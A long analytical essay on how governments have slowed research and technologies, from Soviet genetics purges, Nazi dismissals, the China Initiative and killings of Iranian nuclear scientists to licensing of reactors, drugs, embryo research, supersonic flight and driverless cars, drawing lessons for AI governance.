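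Inspectors could provide better evidence by visiting laboratories at random and publishing how often they find violations, though they can only visit laboratories they know about. Researchers could also survey scientists anonymously about rules they have broken or experiments they have dropped. After 2001, the United States passed new security legislation while Germany kept its existing safety laws, so comparing the two countries might show what the American rules added.

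The burden that vetting and punishment place on research is much easier to measure than the attacks they prevent. Researchers who obey the law publish papers, keep accounts and answer surveys, but an attack that never happened leaves no such evidence. Studies of these rules will therefore tend to find a clear burden and uncertain benefits, even when the rules work.

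## What happened to research when states drove out, frightened or killed scientists

Prosecutions and background checks affect scientists one at a time, but some governments have dismissed, jailed, frightened or killed scientists in large numbers. Most of these acts were unjust and some were atrocities, and describing their effects on research does not endorse them. They show how much a field depends on particular people, and therefore what a state could achieve by putting pressure on those people. Of the cases here, only the attacks on Iran's nuclear scientists were meant to stop a dangerous technology.

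### Soviet genetics

In the 1920s Soviet geneticists had an international reputation. One of their leaders, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries so that breeders could develop better crops. His later rival, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, led a school that denied the existence of genes and held that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) attributes part of Lysenko's appeal to his promise of faster results. Millions of Soviet citizens were dying of hunger, and he promised new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the geneticists' four or five.

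The terror began long before the Soviet state banned genetics in 1948. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences. Lysenko and an ally denounced Vavilov to the prime minister in 1939. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. The purge of his plant institute killed at least ten leading researchers and sent 12 to prison or exile for many years, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Even so, schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko, until the ban.

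The ban came at a week-long meeting of the academy that summer. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance, and at the end Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved it. Eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics, and seven of them later recanted. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, could not return to science for ten years. Later in August the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. The universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or senior posts. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments.

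Gordin's *Lysenko unemployed* dates the Soviet ban on genetics from 1948 to 1965, but disputes the usual story of Lysenko's rise and fall. The ban ended gradually. After Stalin's death in 1953, some dismissed biologists returned to Leningrad's university, and in 1956 and 1957 physics institutes gave geneticists laboratories. But the first new genetics textbook appeared only in 1963, and Lysenko's followers continued to run university departments after he lost the government's support in 1964. A student who was 18 when the ban began would have been about 35 when it fully ended, so the country had lost most of a generation of geneticists as well as those it had dismissed.

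Some genetics work continued under Lysenko's name. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's school. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, other leading breeders also pretended to follow Lysenko.

Genetics continued abroad, where James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, five years into the ban. Even Soviet allies differed in their response. Bulgaria and China persecuted geneticists, while East German biologists largely ignored Lysenko. The ban set Soviet genetics back by many years, but any delay to genetics worldwide was probably much shorter. There may still have been some delay, because nobody knows what Soviet geneticists would have found without the ban. Rapoport, for example, had been studying chemicals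 that cause mutations, and he told the 1948 meeting that biologists were about to discover what genes are.

Soviet party ideologists planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because nuclear research had military value. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) points out that Soviet science as a whole made remarkable advances in this period. Stalin suppressed genetics, which he had been told was useless, but spared physics, which he needed for a bomb. The suppression of genetics is therefore poor evidence that a government would give up a technology it considers valuable, although it does show that a government can badly misjudge which technologies are valuable.

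### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings in Germany

Soviet geneticists lost their colleagues, textbooks and experimental material at about the same time, so it is hard to say which loss did the most damage. It is usually just as hard to tell whether a university department does well because of its people or its equipment, since good scientists attract money and are themselves drawn to good laboratories.

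Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, avoided this problem by studying two events unrelated to how well a department was doing. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, and bomb damage also varied widely between departments, so Waldinger could estimate how much each kind of loss reduced scientific output.

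Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the loss of scientists, but only to about the 48th after the loss of physical capital. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than these averages suggest.

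One likely reason for the difference is that a university with the money can rebuild a laboratory in a few years. A dismissed professor would have trained students and attracted colleagues, who would have trained others in turn.

These results come from departments that kept working in fields the government still allowed, so they do not show what would happen if a state banned a whole field, or what German science lost in total. Research also depends more on expensive equipment now than it did in the 1930s. Frontier AI is an extreme case, because even the best researchers cannot train a leading model without a great many chips. Buildings and machines might therefore matter more in AI than they did in the departments Waldinger studied.

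Many of the dismissed scientists continued working abroad. The physicist Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* recounts that Allied and Soviet forces raced near the end of the war to capture the scientists who had stayed in Germany, partly to use them in their own nuclear programmes. The dismissals weakened German universities, but they did not slow the development of nuclear weapons and may have sped it up.

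### American scientists with ties to China

Fear can reduce research even when nearly everyone keeps their job. From 2018 to 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also looked for spies in universities. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that it had found very little, if any, evidence of trade secrets passing to China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, which publish many of the researchers affected.

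The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began its own investigations in the same year. It asked universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support when they received federal grants. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but criminal investigations were rare.

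Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured what happened to everyone else. They identified 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written a paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and compared this group with 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not in China. For each group, they measured how publications changed from 2015–2018, before the investigations could have had much effect, to 2019–2021. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general slowdown during the pandemic.

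The scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database than if they had kept pace with the comparison group. They had averaged about six papers a year, so this was roughly one paper fewer per scientist every eight years. Citations of their papers fell 10.1%. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a paper without a Chinese co-author may have fewer readers in China, but Jia and colleagues also found a decline when they counted only hit papers.

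The decline fits the investigations better than the pandemic, although China's strict pandemic rules could have disrupted joint research with China more than with other countries. The gap between the two groups began to change in 2019, before the pandemic. The decline was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, and among scientists whose family names suggested Asian heritage.

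The affected group included about 164 scientists for each one in a disclosed case. Most cannot have been investigated, so much of the decline was probably due to a chilling effect. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, and several said they had become less willing to start projects with people in China. They had also lost time changing topics and had fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and some had lost grants. New partners in other countries did not make up for the lost Chinese ones, at least in the first few years.

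For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in the United States about their fears. Most felt the chilling effect of possible investigations, although an overwhelming majority still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Some were considering leaving the country, especially junior faculty and people with federal grants. Others, particularly in engineering and computer science, were thinking about no longer applying for federal grants. The sample was not random, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true level of fear may have been lower. Some of those who considered leaving may never have left. Applications to the National Science Foundation fell between 2011 and 2020, but the China Initiative began in 2018, so it cannot explain the whole decline.

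Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to move abroad after 2018. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that fewer authors listed both an American and a Chinese institution, and attributes the decline in joint work more to politics than to the pandemic. China may have gained some talented researchers, but it also lost research partners. In both the United States and China, scientific output grew more slowly in the fields that the NIH investigations had affected most.

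The American government slowed medical research without intending to. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research, reports that Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a difficult climate for Asian researchers. If a campaign against a few hundred people can slow research by accident, a government could presumably slow it more on purpose. But it was hard to control who became afraid. The fear reduced ordinary medical research by people who had broken no rule, and there is little evidence that it stopped much espionage.

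### Iran's nuclear scientists

In a Georgia Tech article, two political scientists report that they have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, against nine national nuclear programmes.

The attacks on Iranian scientists are the best-known recent cases. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings before June 2025, mostly in 2010–2012 and 2020, and attributes them to Israel. A Georgia Tech article counts ten since 2007. In November 2020 attackers used a remotely operated machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and became head of Iran's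 atomic energy organisation the next year.

These early killings did not stop the programme from growing. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran began enriching uranium to as much as 60%, far above the 4% or less that power stations need. By mid-2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The killings may still have had an effect, because many of the dead had worked on weapon design rather than enrichment. But the Institute for Science and International Security, which stresses how much damage the later attacks did, considers the earlier losses manageable for Iran in the long term.

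Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, during a 12-day war in which it and the United States also bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Israeli military named 11 nuclear scientists it had killed. Iranian media reports brought the total to 19, although one of the others, an AI expert, may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded. Many family members died too. The 11 had an average age of 60, and six were explosives experts. All had links to SPND, the military research organisation that Western governments suspect of preserving Iran's ability to build a bomb.

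Israel also threatened a much larger group of scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. In terms of Becker's formula for deterrence, this raised both the punishment and the chance of being caught. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, thinks fear could make the dead scientists' successors less willing to work on weapons. But the attacks might also make Iran's leaders want a bomb more, according to Georgia Tech's article.

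The killings continued in the war that began in February 2026. An Israeli security source quoted in *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) said the targets included scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and the people who might replace the dead. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, an article about the earlier attacks, argues that states try to kill scientists when they see no military or diplomatic option. That explanation does not fit these wars, in which Israel killed scientists and bombed nuclear sites at the same time.

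Estimates of the delay vary. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards their estimate was nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, so the combined attacks had added about six months. Two months into the 2026 war, Israel had killed more scientists but the estimate had not changed, perhaps because Iran still had its enriched uranium. The researcher Nicole Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran could produce a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. The nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai thinks the strikes delayed the programme significantly but left Iran with the resources to rebuild it (Cohen 2026, *The threat from Isfahan*).

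These figures show how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, not when it will have one. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency say that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. If it never starts again, the lost months will make no difference.

The estimates also combine the effects of killing scientists, wrecking plants and burying uranium. Waldinger could separate the effect of losing people from that of losing buildings because German departments had suffered different losses, but Iran is a single country that lost both at once. The attacks also made it harder to find out what Iran is doing. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that in October 2026 the head of the atomic energy agency said it had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, but most of Iran's nuclear sites were closed to inspectors. A month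 later inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites, and the agency was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### What disappears with the people

Iranian officials said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and Georgia Tech's article suggests that thousands more may be working in the country. If there were 2,000, the 11 on Israel's list would be about half of one per cent of them. But those 11 were senior people with rare experience, and Waldinger found that losing stars does far more damage than losing average scientists.

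A field is more likely to lose a skill when few people have it. As a rough calculation, suppose a field loses 30% of its specialists at random. A skill that only one of them had would have a 30% chance of disappearing. If three people had it, the chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and with ten people it would be about six in a million. An attacker who knows which three people have the skill is much more likely to eliminate it than random losses are, especially by killing them on the same night and destroying their notes.

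David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, similarly told Reuters, in the report that The Straits Times republished, that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but know-how can be lost. He thinks the killings have made Iran less certain to produce a bomb that works as intended. In a secret programme, only a few people may know how all the parts fit together. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We’ll Go No More Enriching* argues that the loss of knowledge specific to the nuclear programme will hurt Iran in the near term, although the country still has its scientific base, and survivors and foreign partners can rebuild what was lost over time. Another risk, according to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, is that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to other states or groups that want nuclear weapons.

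Knowledge of how to build frontier AI is less open than Soviet genetics, which anyone abroad could study from published papers, but more widely shared than a secret bomb design. Developers keep some of their methods to themselves, but people at several companies in at least two countries know how to train a leading model. Losing many of them could slow one company or country for years without removing the skill from the world. Governments seem to know how valuable these people are, and China has limited foreign travel by some AI staff. A government that drove its own AI researchers away could repeat Germany's experience, losing people its laboratories could not easily replace to a rival that employed them.

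## What the records of licensing regimes show

Most governments that want to control a technology license it and decide case by case what to allow, rather than drive anyone out. Licensing leaves better evidence than prosecution does, because regulators publish what they approve and companies record what they build. But when activity falls after a new licensing rule, the rule may not be the reason, since companies also give up projects because customers disappear or costs rise.

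### Nuclear power in the United States

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC began work in January 1975, taking over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened a "regulatory ratchet" until new nuclear plants became uneconomical. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging.

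Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The yearly figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
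| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably did not cause the collapse in reactor orders during its first year. Orders had already fallen by a third in 1974, before the agency existed, and it could hardly have written enough rules in a few months to stop an industry. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 came too late to explain the collapse, since utilities had placed their last order in 1978.

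Slower growth in demand is a better explanation. Until 1972, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year, which would double it in ten years. Then the 1973 oil embargo raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s, regional forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year, or 20–51% over a decade. A utility that had planned to double its capacity now needed only a fifth to a half of the new plants.

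The Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, also collected the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half of the cancellations. Trouble raising money contributed to 44 and was the only reason for five. Changing rules and slow licensing contributed to 37 but were never the only reason. In 18 cases, another source of power had become cheaper. State authorities blocked six reactors by refusing a certificate.

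Other accounts from the period give similar reasons. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five causes, with weaker growth in demand first and a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system third. A report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* gives the causes as an unexpected drop in demand in 1974 and inflation, which made it harder for utilities to raise capital.

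These lists probably understate the regulator's part. Stricter rules made plants slower and more expensive to build, so they also contributed to the shortage of money and to coal's advantage. Over the same years utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel generating units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Weak demand affected both kinds of plant, but reactors took longer to build, needed more capital and had less predictable costs. However, we can't compare the cancellation rates without knowing how many fossil-fuel units utilities had ordered.

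### How much of the cost came from safety rules

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the costs of 107 American reactors. The cost of a reactor more than doubled with each doubling of the total capacity built, rather than falling with experience. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, so the increase was not due to utilities switching to new ones.

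The researchers then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 items and compared the cost of each in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that between 1976 and 1988 labour costs rose by 18.7% a year and material costs by 7.7%. More than half of the labour costs were for engineers, supervisors, quality inspectors and other professionals.

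Both new safety rules and bad management would create work for these people. To separate the two, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the increase in its cost since 1976 directly to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting construction. The rest came from design changes and falling productivity. Interviews with building workers from the period suggest they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, the site was overcrowded, or crews got in each other's way.

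The 30% figure is probably too low for the full effect of regulation. Some of the design changes were made partly for safety, and productivity fell most sharply just after Three Mile Island, when the NRC began to demand much more documentation. But the containment building directly accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the figure may not apply to everything else.

Comparing countries could show whether reactors inevitably become more expensive. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. The Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of the three worked, notes in a summary of the same title that a single Korean company designs, builds, owns and runs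 the country's reactors. South Korea also began by importing large, proven designs. Stable regulation may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from these other advantages. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that hardly anyone outside the industry has checked the Korean figures.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively and of leaving out interest. The second complaint matters a great deal for judging a regulator, because a study that leaves out interest misses much of the cost of delay. If a utility spends evenly throughout construction and pays 8% interest, interest adds about a fifth to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about two thirds to the cost of one that takes twelve.

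Regulation better explains why reactor orders never resumed than why they stopped. Falling demand and expensive credit ended the boom. By the time utilities needed new plants again, reactors had become so slow and costly to build that coal, and later cheap natural gas, looked safer to investors. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in the 1980s that no utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor. Heninger's ratchet was real, but the industry it affected had already lost much of its market.

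The restraint also took a long time to show, because utilities kept finishing plants they had ordered earlier. The number of working reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, and nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of American electricity. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted at least 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure in 1994 was 99 gigawatts. Restraint explains only part of the gap, because the forecast assumed growth in demand that never came. AI Impacts estimates that supplying another fifth of the country's electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 premature deaths a year from air pollution. These figures assume that better regulation would have made reactors much cheaper, which the cost studies only partly support.

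The effect on reactor development may have been larger than the effect on electricity supply. Heninger notes that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970, although American rules never applied to those countries. With few orders, nobody had much reason to pay for developing a new kind of reactor.

### The NRC since 2025

The US government is now trying to reverse the tightening of its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. In March 2026 the agency finished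 a new licensing system for all types of reactor, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. A rule published in November sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The NRC is issuing construction permits faster. In March 2026, after a technical review of less than 18 months, it approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, the first commercial reactor it had approved in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). TerraPower had started building by late April (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). The NRC has since approved a small reactor in Tennessee and a four-reactor plant in Texas, the third advanced project to get a permit in 2026 (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*). All three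 projects will need a separate licence before they can operate.

Faster licensing does not guarantee that anyone will build a reactor. The Tennessee Valley Authority had its permit but had not announced a construction date, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. Heatmap counts only three American reactors completed this century, and the last two, in Georgia, took about 14 years from the start of site work. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts the fees for a combined licence at $50–100 million and the average review at six years. The fees are at most 1% of the cost of a $10 billion plant. A shorter review would save time but would not fix lost tools and overcrowded sites.

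The NRC also risks missing something. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff unusually fast and may have to cut nearly 200 more jobs. One of its commissioners told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people.

### New drugs

Drug regulators control development as well as sale. Before an American company can test a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its results from animal tests and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 trials test mainly for side effects in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials give a first idea of whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA can stop a trial at any stage. The company asks for permission to sell the drug only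 after all three phases.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated success rates for 2011–2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). About 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of the remainder passed phase 3, and the FDA approved 91% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Together, these rates mean that about 8% of drugs entering phase 1 were approved. The FDA therefore stops very few drugs at the final decision. It has its effect mainly by requiring evidence from trials, because companies abandon drugs that do badly in them.

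Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it, but its American distributor had sent more than two million tablets to doctors for "investigational" use, which the law hardly restricted. In 1962 Congress closed this gap by giving the FDA control over human trials. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked.

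In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the economic cost of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced a little over 40 new drugs a year before the amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Using the size of the drug market in earlier years, Peltzman predicted that companies would have continued to introduce close to 40 a year without the new law, so he attributed nearly all of the roughly 60% fall to it. He also thought the law had kept few useless drugs off the market, and compared its net effect on patients to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

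Critics answered that new drugs had already become less common before 1962, and that scientists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s. A model based on market size could not detect that. Peltzman also counted every new drug equally, whether it was a near copy of an existing pill or the first treatment for a disease.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If both countries faced the same scientific difficulties, those difficulties explain a threefold fall, and American regulation also roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. That would be a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate. The twofold figure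 may be too low, because Britain also introduced stricter checks after thalidomide.

The FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 31%, ineffective. This is strong evidence against Peltzman's claim that the market before 1962 contained few useless drugs. Some of the fall in new drugs after 1962 therefore came from fewer ineffective drugs reaching the market.

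The 1962 law is still in force, and the FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, more than companies introduced in an average year before the law passed, though research now costs far more. The speed of review also depends on staffing. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and over the following decade its typical decision time fell from about two years to about one. The standard of evidence remained in place, so part of the earlier delay had come from applications waiting for a reviewer.

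### Human embryos in Britain

Britain licenses embryo research itself, long before there is anything to sell. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each research project, inspects the laboratory and holds a named person responsible for it. It may not license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's main axis), whichever comes first. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for breaking this limit and two years for unlicensed work within it.

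There is no public record of a prosecution for breaking the 14-day limit. This is weak evidence of compliance, because for about 25 years nobody could have broken the limit. Embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much longer than a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and both stopped because of the limit. The American team was following scientific guidelines, since no federal law set a limit. The British law has therefore restrained feasible research for only about ten years.

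A licence has allowed controversial research to go ahead within the limit. In 2016 the HFEA let Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London edit genes in embryos to study early development, on condition that nobody implanted them. At the time, He Jiankui was working in a country with much vaguer rules. Niakan could get publishable results legally, and she had a good deal to lose by exceeding her licence.

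The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is probably not the main reason that Britain does little embryo research. HFEA figures show that patients donated 17,925 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. Many patients are treated at private clinics, which often have no connection with a research laboratory, and the consent forms are complicated. Parliament wrote some of that complexity into law, but the law does not forbid clinics from offering patients the choice to donate.

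The limit may soon change. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer embryo culture from its list of forbidden experiments, and in 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days. The HFEA backed the same limit in late 2024, but only Parliament can change the law. Supporters say that studying the third and fourth weeks, when the organs begin to form, could explain many miscarriages and birth defects. Scientists can study later stages with tissue from terminated pregnancies, but they have very little material from these two weeks. Opponents reply that Parliament agreed to allow the research only because of the limit, which was a moral compromise, and that moving it as soon as it becomes inconvenient would show that it was never a real limit.

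Researchers have found a way around the limit by growing models of embryos from stem cells. The 1990 Act does not clearly cover these models, and British scientists published a voluntary code for them in 2024. If the models become good enough, the limit will still protect embryos, but researchers will be able to learn much of what it now keeps them from finding out.

### Supersonic airliners

The American ban on supersonic flight restricted where people could fly a supersonic aircraft but did not stop anyone from building one. An aircraft that flies faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 booms. About a quarter of residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the booms. In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration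 (FAA) banned civil but not military aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, except with special permission, such as for tests.

Airlines obeyed the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, flew to New York and Washington from the late 1970s until 2003, but it slowed to below the speed of sound before it reached the coast. The ban kept supersonic service off the routes between New York and California, which might have been among the most profitable in the world.

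But the ban came after most of the damage to the industry. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA, two large American airlines, gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, three months before the FAA's rule. They may have expected the ban, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970. They also had good commercial reasons, since Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet. The oil embargo later that year made its economics even worse. Only British Airways and Air France ended up flying it regularly, with 14 aircraft.

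The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, gives a rough idea of what might have happened without a ban. It was free to fly over an enormous country but made only 55 passenger flights, in 1977 and 1978. The aircraft was unreliable as well as expensive, so it is not a fair test of what Boeing could have done, but its record suggests that permission to fly over land would not have been enough.

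The ban may have done more to hold back the next generation of aircraft. Because it limited speed rather than noise, a company that made the boom much quieter still could not have sold its aircraft for flights across America. NASA engineers kept studying quieter designs, but private investors had little reason to fund one.

In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound over California, high enough and slowly enough that the boom did not reach the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise limit. NASA's X-59, an experimental jet with a long nose designed to reduce the boom to a quiet thump, first flew in October. If airlines start flying supersonic routes over America, the delay will have been more than 50 years, but nobody can say how much of it the FAA caused.

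### Driverless cars

California requires a company to get permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it tests driverless cars on public roads, and again before it offers them to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any time of day.

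On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it as it tried to pull over. According to the Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

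The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees tried to play the full video to officials over a bad internet connection, then did not tell them what it showed. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California.

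The fines had little to do with this. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. Together these came to about $2.1 million, around 0.02% of what General Motors had spent. In Becker's formula, the loss of permission to operate was by far the largest part of the punishment.

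Regulators were only part of the reason Cruise ended. The company lost more than $3 billion in 2023, and General Motors said it was leaving because the business would take too much time and money to expand in an increasingly competitive market. A richer or more patient owner might have waited for the permits to come back. But a company losing money every day needs to keep growing, and Cruise lost a year while its main rival expanded.

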